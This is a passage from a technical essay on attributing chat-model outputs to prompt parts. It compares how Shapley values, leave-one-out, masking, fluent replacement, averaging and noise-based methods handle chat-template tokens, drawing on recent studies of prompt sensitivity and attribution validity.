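An analyst who scores formatting should at least keep each marker whole. In Llama's template, the opening marker, role name, closing marker and blank line belong in one group. A marker should also stay whole when the tokenizer splits it into ordinary text tokens, which can happen when a developer uses one model's template with another model's tokenizer.

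The analyst next chooses how to handle the template's markers. One option is to group a role header and an end-of-turn token with the message between them, so that removing the unit removes the whole turn. The analyst can also pool all the formatting into a single player, or hold the template fixed and group only the content. The resulting scores measure different things, even for the short France prompt.

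| Players | Number of players | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| the user's whole turn, with its header and end-of-turn token; the rest held fixed | 1 | the reply is more probable than if the user had sent no message |
| all formatting as one player, and each word as another | 6 | for the template, the reply depends on the chat format; for a word, it depends on the word, partly in prompts without that format (LIME and Shapley value) |
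| the message as one player; the template held fixed | 1 | the reply is more probable than after an empty message |
| each word as a player; the template held fixed | 5 | the reply depends on that word in an intact chat prompt |

Removing each turn together with its markers suits long conversations, because the remaining prompt still consists of complete turns. The analyst should keep the start-of-text token and the final assistant header fixed, since neither belongs to a finished turn. Deleting a user's question but keeping the assistant's answer still leaves a reply to nothing, and some templates reject conversations in which user and assistant don't alternate. Treating the question and its answer as one unit avoids both problems, and grouping a tool call with its result prevents a similar break. The score then can't show which half of the pair mattered.

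Pooling all formatting into a single player shows how much the chat format as a whole contributes. Broken templates also distort the word scores less. In the France prompt, a word is then added after the complete template in half of all orders instead of one in eleven. But in the example with the cousin named Paris, the template was already a single player, and the cousin's name still outranked "France". Pooling is therefore a poor substitute for holding the template fixed when comparing words.

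In models such as Gemma 7B, whose predictions collapse without the start-of-text token, it's also better to leave that token out of the pool and hold it fixed. Otherwise, the template's score may mostly reflect the loss of the attention sink rather than the effect of the chat format.

If the question is about particular words, those words should not be grouped with formatting. In the gating example, suppose a sentence splitter attaches one of the four formatting tokens to word b. The bonus of 3 now requires five players: the three other formatting tokens, word a and the group containing b. Each gets 0.6. The bonus of 1 requires only the three tokens and the group, and adds 0.25 to each of their scores. The group therefore scores 0.85 and word a scores 0.6, although word a has three times the effect of word b in a working prompt. Leave-one-out also ranks the group above word a, with scores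 of 4 and 3.

This can easily happen by accident. A program that splits a formatted prompt at full stops will put the end-of-turn token in the same unit as the assistant header or the last words of the message. Splitting the message before adding the template prevents this. Markers can still be joined to whole turns when the question is about turns, because no word then gets its own score.

### Who chooses the boundaries

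The analyst's choice of segments can change the result even when the model and the prompt stay the same. Suppose two documents in a prompt each contain the fact that the model needs, the first in two separate sentences and the second in one. Any one of these sentences is enough to add 4 to the scored quantity, and repeating the fact adds nothing more. If the documents are the players, each has a Shapley value of 2. If the three sentences are the players, each gets 4/3, so the first document gets twice as much in total as the second.

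Letting users choose the units makes this easier to do without noticing. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users group any words into a unit. The tool removes these units from the text, samples ten replies from the model each time, and counts how many pass a test, such as containing the word "no". It then estimates Shapley values with Kernel SHAP. Users put the text to explain in one field and the surrounding instructions in another, and only the text can be scored. The web version accesses its models through OpenAI's service, so their chat markers can't be players in the Shapley calculation.

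In CafGa's worked example, GPT-4o mini must decide whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who doesn't want raw meat. It answers no. Scoring whole sentences identifies the two that contain these facts, but doesn't show whether the model took into account that tartare is the *only* dish. The user then scores phrases such as "signature and only dish" separately. These phrases score highly, and fidelity rises from 0.77 to 0.96. Fidelity measures how quickly the answer changes when CafGa removes the highest-scoring words, or returns when it adds them back.

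The rise is encouraging, but some of it may be automatic. A unit that contains only the important phrase lets CafGa remove that phrase without the filler around it, so the answer changes after fewer words. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the test is partly circular, since it perturbs the text just as the explanation does, and that its use on groups is questionable. They measure progress in words rather than groups to reduce this problem. Their user also separated the phrases that already looked relevant. A useful control would have been to separate an equally short phrase that should be irrelevant, such as the one about salt.

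Boyle and colleagues also ran a user study. Ten people, none of whom had worked with attribution explanations before, used the tool to build explanations for several tasks. Four machine-learning experts compared these with explanations from MExGen and PartitionSHAP for the same tasks. Each expert saw ten sets of three explanations and picked the most helpful one in each set. On average, they chose the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. The advantage of the human-made explanations was largest for questions that combine several facts, where the experts chose them 75% of the time. For prompts with deliberate errors, the experts chose the human-made explanation half the time and PartitionSHAP's the other half.

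These percentages are rough because there were only four judges. The experts chose the explanation that told them most about the model's reasoning and whether it was right, but they had no independent way to check that reasoning. People tend to draw boundaries around the facts they would use themselves, so others may find the result convincing even if the model used something else. The study therefore supports custom units as a way to communicate an explanation, but provides little evidence that they make the scores more accurate.

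Choosing the segmentation rule before looking at any scores limits this problem. Analysts can still try other boundaries afterwards, but they should also report the original result.

### Refining only the units that score highly

The most obvious drawback of larger units is that they can hide which word mattered most. If "Name the capital of France" is one unit, its score can't show that "France" matters more than "Name". Tokengeist's results suggest how much detail can be lost. With Llama 3.1 8B and average attention, it scored 81.4 out of 100 for finding the right turns in the shorter conversations, but only 47.0 for finding the right words within them. Tang and colleagues attribute part of this gap to their decision to trace whole turns.

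MExGen starts with large units and splits only those that score highly. It rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, then splits a unit if its score is among the $k$ highest and reaches a chosen threshold. For summaries by DistilBART, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split at most three sentences, with a threshold of about one third. For the larger models, they split the top quarter of sentences without a threshold, and for question answering they split only the top sentence.

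Scoring sentences first and then splitting only the top-scoring ones into words saves most of the runs. For a prompt of 100 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out takes 101 runs to score the sentences, including the original prompt, and 60 more to score the words in the top three. Scoring every word from the start would take 2,001. The segmentation rule is also automatic, so the analyst can't keep adjusting the boundaries to make the result look right.

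Boyle and colleagues criticize MExGen because refinement can find a decisive word only if the unit containing it scores highly. A unit can score low when the effects of its parts cancel. The sentence about the lovely room and the bad food would score 0 and stay whole, although both clauses had large effects. Under leave-one-out, two sentences that state the same fact can also stay whole. MExGen's rule favors positive scores, so a sentence that makes the reply much less probable gets a rescaled score near −1 and is unlikely to be split.

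An analyst can catch many of these cases with a few extra runs. Ranking units by absolute score includes those with strongly negative scores. Splitting a small random sample of low-scoring sentences can reveal effects that cancel out, and removing sentences with similar content together can reveal repeated facts. If several of these checks find large effects, the initial units were too coarse for that prompt.

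The same approach works for formatting. An analyst can begin by treating the whole template, except a fixed start-of-text token, as one player, and stop there if its score is small and there is no reason to suspect cancellation. If the score is large, the analyst can separate the opening role header from the boundary that ends the user's message and starts the reply. For the France prompt, this split requires only two more leave-one-out runs. Splitting the boundary further into the end-of-turn token and the assistant header is worthwhile only if the analyst keeps the boundary's joint score alongside the separate ones, since either marker may be able to substitute for the other.

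## The case against blanking tokens out

Scoring whole sentences or turns still requires removing them and running the model on what is left. The most critical view of perturbation methods is that such a run is informative only if the model has learned what a gap means, and most chat models have had no training that would teach them this. On this view, choosing better units to score or holding the template fixed isn't enough, because the model still hasn't learned to interpret a message like "Name the capital of" followed by an underscore.

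*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses the term missingness bias for the systematic shift in predictions that gaps in the input cause. In its example, blanking out unimportant regions of a medical scan pushes a classifier toward "healthy" even when the tumor is still visible, so those regions wrongly get credit as evidence of a tumor. Something similar could happen in a chat. If a model asks for clarification whenever a word is missing, every word gets credit for preventing that request.

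### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, require two things of a faithful attribution. The first is agreement, which means that the scores predict what happens when someone perturbs the input. If $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change that the scores predict, then

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

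for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. The other is validity, which means that the perturbed inputs are of a kind that the model met in training, or that its developers explicitly prepared it for.

Leave-one-out satisfies agreement for single removals, because each score is the observed change. It can fail when several parts are removed together. In Delaunay's medical note, for example, the two warning signs have low scores, which wrongly suggests that removing both would change little.

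Validity is the harder condition to meet. Madsen and colleagues argue that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks are all unfamiliar to an ordinary model, so its output reflects how it extrapolates rather than what the missing token contributed. Taken strictly, their argument rules out almost every perturbation score for commonly used chat models.

The validity objection, that deleting tokens gives the model unfamiliar input, is much stronger against deleting a formatting token than against deleting "the". People leave out words and misspell them, so a chat model has probably seen many messages like "Name capital of France". But software adds the end-of-turn token, so the model has rarely if ever seen a user's message without it.

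### Models that learn to read a gap

A masked-diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden text. During training, software picks a masking rate between 0 and 1, replaces tokens with a special mask token at that rate, and trains the model to recover the originals. The model sees texts ranging from nearly complete to nearly empty. It learns to treat the mask as a placeholder for an unknown token, whereas a model trained only to predict the next token has no equivalent.

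Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built such a model, Steerling-8B. For instruction tuning, they used Llama 3's chat template without the start-of-text token. They trained the model to predict only the reply but masked tokens throughout the conversation, including the role markers, so it often had to answer with parts of the template hidden. LLaDA, another masked-diffusion model, had masks only in the reply during instruction tuning. Its mask token is familiar from earlier training, but masked words in a chat prompt are less familiar. An analyst who wants a valid gap therefore needs to know how the developers ran instruction tuning as well as pretraining.

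In Steerling-8B, masking the end-of-turn token is a fair test of whether the model depends on it. I expect the token to get a low score, since the model had to learn to work without it. That result would be weak evidence about an ordinary chat model, because the training that makes masking a fair test probably also makes Steerling-8B less dependent on its template.

The paper presents its authors' own model and offers little evidence for the input scores. The four interpretability metrics it tracks through training all concern the model's internal concepts, not the importance of input tokens. The input scores come from integrated gradients, which follow a path from the mask's vector to the real token's vector, rather than from simply masking a token. The training described in the paper uses only the two ends of this path, a mask or a real token, and never a blend, although the paper describes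 the whole path as states the model was trained on. Plain masking would fit the paper's definition of validity better.

Most analysts also can't choose their model based on its placeholder token. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA 8B and 55.4% for Llama 3 8B, both of which were trained with more compute. Analysts could instead fine-tune an existing model on masked prompts, but Madsen and colleagues expect this to give weaker guarantees than masking throughout training. The scores would then explain the fine-tuned model, which may behave differently from the one people use.

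Three other repairs leave the model as it is and change the perturbation instead.

### Replacing words with fluent alternatives

An alternative to blanking tokens out is to replace them with words that fit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, did this to compare attribution methods on Gemma 2B, a small, now old model from Google. They first trained separate language models as editors. Each training example was a text with 5% to 50% of its tokens masked, followed by its label, such as "positive", and the complete text. The editors learned to fill in the masked tokens so that the text matched the label.

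To test an attribution method, the researchers masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores in a new sentence and had the editor fill the gaps to suit Gemma's second most likely label. If Gemma's answer didn't change, they masked another 10%, up to half of the sentence. With a good method, replacing only a few tokens should change the answer.

An altered sentence counted as out-of-distribution if Gemma assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table shows the share of such sentences among altered movie reviews when the tokens to replace were selected using a form of leave-one-out.

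| Replacement | Gemma fine-tuned on the task | Off-the-shelf instruct Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B editor | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B editor | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J 6B editor | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| nothing (deletion) | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| unknown-word token | 1.8% | 97.3% |
| mask token | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| text unchanged, but attention to the tokens blocked | 0.1% | 62.6% |

For the instruct model, nearly every sentence with a mask or unknown-word token was out-of-distribution, while most of the editors' sentences were not. Deletion fell in between, with 20% to 81% of sentences out-of-distribution, depending on which attribution method picked the tokens.

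The fine-tuned model's low rates are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them as a sign that fine-tuning makes a model resilient to damaged text. But they also cite research showing that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect such text. The fine-tuned Gemma may instead have become worse at detecting odd sentences.

For the instruct model, the three editors produced similar rankings of the attribution methods, but the rankings from cruder replacements correlated poorly. This supports fluent replacement, though some agreement was likely anyway because all three editors had the same kind of training.

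An analyst could use a similar editor to compute scores by replacing one word at a time and measuring the change in the reply's probability. The scores would be uninformative for most formatting tokens. For example, only the end-of-turn token fits between a user's message and an assistant header, so a good editor would put it back and its score would be exactly zero.

### Averaging over the alternatives

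Shilpika and colleagues avoid relying on any one replacement by averaging over every token that could stand in the same place. The averaging needs a weight for each candidate, and a left-to-right model doesn't supply one directly, because it predicts a token only from the text before it. Bayes' rule provides the rest:

$$B(q) = \frac{P(q \mid p_{<\mu})\, P(p_{>\mu} \mid p_{<\mu}, q)}{\sum_{q'} P(q' \mid p_{<\mu})\, P(p_{>\mu} \mid p_{<\mu}, q')}.$$

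Here $q$ is a candidate for position $\mu$, and $p_{<\mu}$ and $p_{>\mu}$ are the parts of the prompt before and after it. A candidate gets a large weight if the model expects it after the earlier text and also expects the later text to follow it. The score $A_\mu$ is the log of the ratio between $P(r \mid p)$, the probability of the original reply $r$ under the real prompt $p$, and the weighted average. That average includes the original token $p_\mu$, so it can't be smaller than $B(p_\mu)\,P(r \mid p)$. This puts a ceiling on the score:

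$$A_\mu \le -\log B(p_\mu).$$

The easier a token is to guess from the rest of the prompt, the lower its maximum score, however badly the model would fail without it. The table illustrates this with the France prompt. All the numbers are invented, and the deletion scores are the ones from the original example.

| Token | Weight of the original token | Average reply probability with other tokens | Deletion score | Averaged score |
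|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.20 | 0.001 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| end-of-turn token | 0.98 | 0.008 | 4.5 | 0.02 |

"France" keeps a substantial score because many other countries could have appeared in its place. The end-of-turn token loses nearly all of its score, and no one has to label it as a formatting token for this to happen.

Developers usually leave the prompt out of the training loss in instruction tuning, so a chat model may never have learned to predict the end of a user's message or the header that follows it. Its weights for formatting tokens could then be poor, and 0.98 may be optimistic. Analysts should check the weights before trusting a low score.

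The ceiling also affects ordinary words. In "the capital of the United States", "United" and "States" are each easy to guess from the other, so both could score near zero even though the full name determines the answer. Scoring the name as one unit would avoid this, but the average would then be over pairs of tokens.

A score near zero can mean that a token is easy to guess or that it has no effect. Shilpika and colleagues distinguish these cases by the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_q B(q) \log B(q)$, which is low when only a few candidates fit. In most of their eight models, tokens with scores near zero had low entropy. The exceptions were GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two older models, where many such tokens had high entropy. A formatting token with low entropy and a score near zero is predictable but may still be necessary.

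Candidate replacement tokens can also help improve a prompt. Llama 3.2 1B gave a muddled answer to a prompt whose two parts were labeled "Passage" and "Question". The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model ranked the ending of "Sentence" higher. When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered the question properly, as it did with the nonsense word "Passentence".

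With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, computing the exact scores for the fifteen-token France prompt would take 1.5 million evaluations. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most probable candidates, but leave this for future work.

### Adding noise instead of a gap

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, keep every token in place and blur it slightly. They add random noise to a token's embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the model, and limit the noise so that the model's prediction stays the same. The method has four steps:

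1. Draw a random noise vector as long as an embedding.
2. For each token, search for the largest multiple of this noise that the token's embedding can take before the model's predicted next token changes.
3. Take the smallest of these multiples over the whole prompt.
4. Add that much noise to each token in turn. Its score is the resulting drop in the probability of the original prediction.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used ten noise vectors per prompt. They tested the method on six models with up to nine billion parameters, using unfinished texts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". The table shows faithfulness relative to random scores, averaged over the models, on a logarithmic scale where zero means no better than random.

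| Task | Noiser | Leave-one-out | LIME | Best of the nine other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| completing a fact | 1.81 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.59 (gradient times input) |
| recalling a related word after a distraction | 5.07 | 3.01 | 0.48 | 3.01 (leave-one-out) |
| continuing a Wikipedia text | 5.58 | 3.67 | 1.54 | 3.67 (leave-one-out) |

Noiser came first for every model and task. However, the faithfulness measure hides random parts of each token's vector, which is more like adding noise than deleting a word, so the measure may favor Noiser. The middle row also needs some caution because, for eight of the nine other methods, the paper lists the same figures to four decimal places for two different Gemma models, which is probably a copying error.

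It's also doubtful that bounded noise satisfies validity. The model was trained on the embeddings of real tokens, and the embedding of "France" with noise added isn't one of them. An unchanged prediction shows that the model tolerates the noise, but not that it has learned to treat the noise as missing information. Noiser therefore measures how sensitive the model is to a small distortion rather than what it would do without the word.

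Formatting tokens can interfere with the method even if nobody reports their scores. Suppose "France" can take noise of size 0.2 before the prediction changes, but one formatting marker can take only 0.02. The marker then sets the limit for the whole prompt, so every word gets a tenth of the noise it would otherwise get. The words' scores shrink and may become hard to tell apart. Leaving formatting tokens out of the search in the second step prevents this.

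### What could replace a role marker

Fluent replacement and averaging both depend on alternative tokens, and the template allows very few. Of the ten formatting tokens in the France prompt, only the two role names have obvious alternatives. For example, no other token can start the text or open or close a role header.

The alternatives to a role name are other role names, and substituting one changes who is speaking. Replacing "user" with "system" turns the question about France into an instruction from the developer, and replacing it with "assistant" turns it into something the model said. Replacing the second role name, "assistant", with "user" prompts the model to write the user's next message. These prompts may be well formed, but they don't represent the original conversation with a role name removed.

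The difference between two such prompts can still be informative. Suppose the system message asks for French, the user asks for English, and the model replies in French. If exchanging the two role names lowers the log-probability of that reply from −0.5 to −4, the roles had a large effect on the choice of language. An analyst should report the difference of 3.5 as a comparison between two conversations. Listing it next to the scores of individual words would be misleading, because those scores compare a prompt with and without a word.

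Comparing whole templates follows the same logic but has limited use, because a template is valid for a model only if the model was trained on it. ChatML would be unfamiliar input for a Llama model trained only on Meta's template, so comparing the two would reintroduce the problem the comparison was meant to avoid. Valid comparisons mostly stay within one template, for example with and without a system message or a tool description. If a model was trained on several templates, those can also be compared with each other.

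The validity condition therefore supports keeping the formatting fixed when testing which words mattered, because only the words have reasonable alternatives. It supports comparing complete, valid prompts when testing whether a role or a system message mattered. For an ordinary chat model, a prompt isn't valid if a single marker such as the end-of-turn token is missing, so on this view the marker shouldn't get an importance score.

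Deleting a marker still makes sense when a developer is debugging a faulty template, because the developer is asking about the broken prompt itself.

### What blanking out has in its favor

Deletion is crude, but unlike a plausible replacement, it doesn't add information that favors another answer. In the original France example, deleting "France" left the reply with a log-probability of −3.7, since Paris is a fairly likely guess for an unnamed capital. Replacing the word with "Italy" might lower it to −9 and raise the score from 3.4 to 8.7, mostly because "Italy" makes Rome the likely answer. The editors used by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh go further, because they deliberately rewrite the text to fit a different label.

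Replacements also reflect the preferences of the model that proposes them. In a story about a police officer, Llama 3.2 1B ranked "customs" and "security" well above "police", so the averaged score for "police" depends on the kinds of officer that model predicts. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor may exploit a shortcut in the model under study, such as a word that affects its output too strongly. The answer would then change because of what the editor added, not what it removed. Their largest editor also produced the strangest text for the instruct model, so a bigger replacement model isn't necessarily better.

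A score from an unfamiliar prompt may still rank words usefully, and the same experiments offer some evidence that it does. The table shows the average share of a movie review that the editors had to replace to change Gemma's answer. Reviews for which the answer never changed count as 50%, the most the editors could replace. Lower values are better, and the ranges cover the three editors.

| How the tokens were chosen | Gemma fine-tuned on the task | Off-the-shelf instruct Gemma |
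|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out | 33.4–36.6% | 40.8–41.5% |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1–45.9% | 43.5–44.0% |
| at random | 44.3–46.0% | 44.3–44.8% |

Leave-one-out scored tokens by zeroing them out one at a time, which clearly violates validity. Its top tokens were still better targets for fluent edits than random ones, by a wide margin for the fine-tuned model and a small one for the instruct model. Kernel SHAP, which blanks out many tokens at once, was hardly better than chance. This may be because more gaps do more damage, but too few samples could also explain the result. On news topic classification, no method consistently beat random choice for the instruct model.

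This makes sense if gaps of the same kind distort scores by similar amounts. If every missing word lowers the reply's log-probability by an extra 0.5, all the words' scores are too high but their order is still correct. A missing end-of-turn token may distort scores by a different amount than a missing word, because a chat model's training data contains many messages with a word missing but hardly any without an end-of-turn token.

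## How far the scores depend on choices the analyst makes

The disagreement over formatting tokens would matter little if every reasonable setup gave roughly the same scores. Few researchers have checked whether this is true for chat models. The most thorough test comes from market research, where some analysts now use language models in place of survey respondents and need to know what the simulated answers depend on.

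Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, asked four instruction-tuned models to choose between pairs of products. The current version of the paper, from 2026, tests Qwen 3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. In the main example, Flight A costs 200 dollars and takes five hours, Flight B costs 350 dollars and takes two, and the prompt ends with "Answer with a single letter, A or B." The scored quantity is the log-odds of the two letters given the prompt $x$:

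$$f(x) = \log \frac{P(\text{A} \mid x)}{P(\text{B} \mid x)}.$$

When the score is the log-odds between the two letters, no part of the prompt gets credit merely for making the model answer, as in the comparison of Paris with Rome. But the log-odds leave out every other reply, and on one of the 48 product questions the smaller Gemma gave the two letters only 5% of the total probability.

Mohammadi first changed the layout without changing the words. Adding four zero-width spaces (invisible characters) after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing Flight A from 0.438 to 0.531, making Flight A the more likely answer. Adding a fifth brought the probability to exactly 0.500. Five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing Flight A from 0.915 to 0.593. These probabilities come directly from the models, so they contain no noise from sampling replies.

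A model's sensitivity to layout affects attribution scores, because removing a word usually changes the layout. If an analyst deletes a word but leaves the spaces on both sides of it, the word's score includes the effect of the double space.

### One question in 49 parts

To find out which words the answer depends on, Mohammadi divided the flight question into 49 players: the two prices, the two travel times, and 45 other items (words, punctuation marks and line breaks). An underscore replaced each missing word, while missing line breaks and separate punctuation marks were deleted. The Shapley values come from 1,000 random orders of the players, or about 50,000 runs per question.

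The chat template stayed in place in every run and received no score, so the results concern the wording and layout of the user's message, not special tokens.

The table shows three scores for the same parts of the prompt in Muse Glimmer. Positive scores favor Flight A and negative scores favor Flight B.

| Part | Added alone to a message of underscores | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
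| price of A (200 dollars) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| travel time of A (5 hours) | 0.25 | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| price of B (350 dollars) | −0.25 | −0.03 | 1.50 |
| travel time of B (2 hours) | 0.06 | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "B." at the end of the instruction | −4.94 | −1.30 | −2.00 |
| "B:" in the flight's label | −3.88 | −0.95 | −1.75 |
| "or" in the instruction | −0.12 | −0.72 | −3.06 |
| "A" in the instruction | 0.69 | 0.44 | −1.13 |

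The "B." in the instruction is the most important part of the prompt by Shapley value, and the price of Flight B hardly matters. With leave-one-out, however, removing any one price or travel time moves the log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31, in the direction one would expect from a customer. For example, removing the high price of Flight B makes the model more likely to choose that flight. That price's Shapley value is close to zero because it also averages over prompts in which most other words are missing, where a price alone means little.

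Mohammadi summarizes each set of scores by the share of credit that goes to the prices and times. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of these four players and $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of player $i$, the share is

$$q = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i \in N} |\phi_i|}.$$

For Muse Glimmer on this question, the four values' share is 11.2%, with a 95% interval of 9.8% to 12.4% for the error from sampling orders. If all 49 players had equal scores, the share would be 8.2%.

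The same formula works for the other two columns. With the effects Mohammadi lists for all 49 parts, it gives the prices and times about 3% of the credit when each part is added alone and about 25% under leave-one-out. All three cases use the same model, prompt, placeholder and scored quantity, so the roughly eightfold difference between these two shares comes from the method alone.

The message of underscores also helps to explain why "B." ranks so high. The 49 Shapley values sum to about −3.4 and the complete prompt scores −0.25, so the message of underscores must score about 3.1, which means Muse Glimmer chooses "A" there with a probability of roughly 95%. The Shapley values explain the change from that score to the near tie on the complete prompt, and the two "B" labels account for much of it. This explanation is legitimate, but a market researcher probably wants to know why the model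 is slightly more likely to choose the faster flight than the cheaper one.

Models can use the flights' prices and times even when these receive a low share of the credit. On ten of the sixteen versions of the question, one flight was better in price or time and no worse in the other, and all four models chose it every time, with a probability above 0.9. Even so, the prices and times received a minority of the credit for every model and product. Their median share on the flight questions ranged from 8.6% for Muse Glimmer to 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B.

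#### A persona with almost no credit

A part of the prompt can also change the answer greatly while receiving almost no credit. Mohammadi put the sentence "You are a consumer" in a system message before the flight question. Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing Flight A fell from 0.915 to 0.562, yet the sentence received only about 1% of the credit.

Mohammadi's explanation is that the persona changes how the model responds to the flights. This fits the scores, since the share of the task's credit going to the prices and times rose from 21.2% to 33.5%. But the two results also use different comparisons. The drop in probability comes from comparing a prompt that has a system message with one that has none. The 1% comes from comparing the persona with a system message of underscores, because the method replaces the missing words and leaves the system message in place.

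Some of the drop could therefore come from the presence of a system message, including the markers the template puts around it. Those markers stayed fixed in every run of the Shapley calculation, so they could not receive credit. An analyst can check this by doing one more run with the complete flight question and a system message of underscores. If the probability stays near 0.56, the words of the persona contributed little to the drop.

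### Placeholder, scale and grouping

Mohammadi also tested how much the results depend on the setup by changing one choice at a time for Qwen 3.8 27B on all sixteen flight questions. The rank correlation in the table compares the order of the 49 scores with their order in the main setup. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The last column shows what the prices and times would get if all players had equal scores.

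| Setup | Median share of prices and times | Rank correlation with main setup | Share if all scores were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| main setup: 49 parts, underscores, log-odds | 19.1% | | 8.2% |
| empty string as placeholder | 24.6% | 0.67 | 8.2% |
| random tokens as placeholders, five draws | 19.4–23.3% | 0.58–0.65 | 8.2% |
| probability of "A" as scored quantity | 16.4% | 0.94 | 8.2% |
| log-probability of "A" as scored quantity | 24.2% | 0.94 | 8.2% |
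| ten phrases as players | 40.8% | | 40% |
| four values and one player for everything else | 64.7% | | 80% |

Changing the placeholder hardly affects the median share, which supports Mohammadi's conclusion that the prices and times receive a minority of the credit at the word level. But 29% of the individual word scores changed sign when an empty string replaced the underscore. An analyst who publishes a ranking of words therefore needs to be more careful about the placeholder than one who reports only a total for each part of the prompt.

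The rank correlations probably overstate the placeholder's effect somewhat. Each new placeholder requires new model runs, and many of the 49 parts have scores near zero, so noise alone can change their order. Qwen's results are also less repeatable than the other models'. Its log-odds for the same prompt could differ by up to 0.25 depending on which other prompts the software processed at the same time. But the three scored quantities are calculated from the same runs, so this noise doesn't lower the correlations between them.

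Even an empty placeholder can interact with the chat template. Qwen's template trims spaces from the beginning and end of a message, so if the first or last words are missing, it may also remove the spaces that separated them from the rest. The template's markers are all kept, but its rules still change the text in some runs.

Grouping has the largest effect on the share of credit that goes to the prices and times. In the ten-phrase version, each price or time forms a unit with the words around it, such as "costs". A phrase gets the credit for all its words, and grouping also changes how the Shapley value divides interactions, so the share rises from 19.1% to 40.8%. It rises to 64.7% when all the other words form a single player.

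These increases don't show that the prices and times matter more than the first calculation suggested. The prices and times get more than twice an equal share with 49 players, almost exactly an equal share with ten, and less than an equal share with five. Mohammadi warns that an equal split is simple arithmetic and not a standard for judging a model. The comparison is still useful here, because without it a reader could take 64.7% as evidence that the model relies mostly on the products.

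The results also depend on how the analyst labels each part. If words that appear in every version of the question, such as "flights", "costs" and the letters in the instruction, also count as product information, product information's share rises from 19.1% to 75.7% even though the scores stay the same.

The number of sampled orders matters much less than these choices. When Mohammadi increased it from 1,000 to 10,000 for one question, no part's score changed by more than 0.063, so more samples would have done little to settle a disagreement about players or placeholders.

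### Changing the wording without leaving gaps

All these setups blank out words, so one could object that the model has not learned to interpret gaps. Mohammadi also ran a calculation in which every prompt is a complete question. Its players are ten small edits, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at" or a comma with a semicolon, and one real change, which raises or lowers the price of Flight A. Eleven players give only 2,048 combinations, so Mohammadi could run them all and compute exact Shapley values.

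In Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions. In the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the edits on three quarters of the questions. The effects of small wording changes therefore do not come only from broken prompts.

An edit's effect can also depend on the other edits. Putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds for Flight A by 0.38 when it was the only edit, and lowered them by 0.38 when the other nine were already in place. The edit's Shapley value, which averages its effect over all the orders in which the ten edits can be made, was −0.08. That value is correct, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the line break has no effect.

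Mohammadi found the same problem with a common sales technique. Adding "only" before the price of Flight A raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing that flight from 0.438 to 0.531, exactly as much as four invisible characters did. Mohammadi then added "only" to all 1,024 versions of the question that the ten edits can produce. The word made the model more likely to choose Flight A in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and had no effect in 248.

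Leave-one-out would correctly measure the effect of "only" in the original wording, but that effect doesn't extend to other ways of asking the same question. An analyst who wants to make a general claim about a word therefore has to score it in several versions of the prompt, however carefully they choose the placeholder and the players.

### When the model's own reply can receive credit

Mohammadi's models answer with a single letter, so the reply never becomes part of the input. With a longer reply, the analyst must also decide whether to assign attribution scores to the earlier reply tokens.

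Nguyen studied attribution in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The model answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. For each token of the answer, Nguyen used integrated gradients to score how much every earlier token contributed to the answer token's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability.

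On average, the chat-template tokens received 36% of the attribution, counting positive and negative scores alike. The model's earlier reply received 29%, the user's question 25% and the system prompt 10%. If an analyst dropped the template tokens and rescaled the rest, the model's earlier reply would appear to be the largest influence, at 45%.

The template's 36% share comes from integrated gradients, which follow a path from zero vectors to the real prompt and don't measure the effect of deleting the template. Much of that share went to the start-of-text token, an attention sink. Leave-one-out could give the template tokens a larger or smaller share.

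The figure is also less exact than it looks. The scores should add up to the total change in the logit, but in this model they often don't, because the model's choice of subnetworks can change abruptly from one point on the path to the next. In a test on 60 of the questions with 200 steps along the path, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the total change was 47% of that change. It fell to 17% when Nguyen kept the subnetworks that the model had chosen for the real prompt. Whether to hold the subnetworks fixed is another choice the analyst makes.

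#### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help the model predict that an adjective such as "noir" comes next, so they can rightly receive most of the credit for that token. But the model wrote "noir" instead of "blanc" because the prompt contains the word "black". Dismissing the prompt because the French words score highly would be the self-attribution fallacy.

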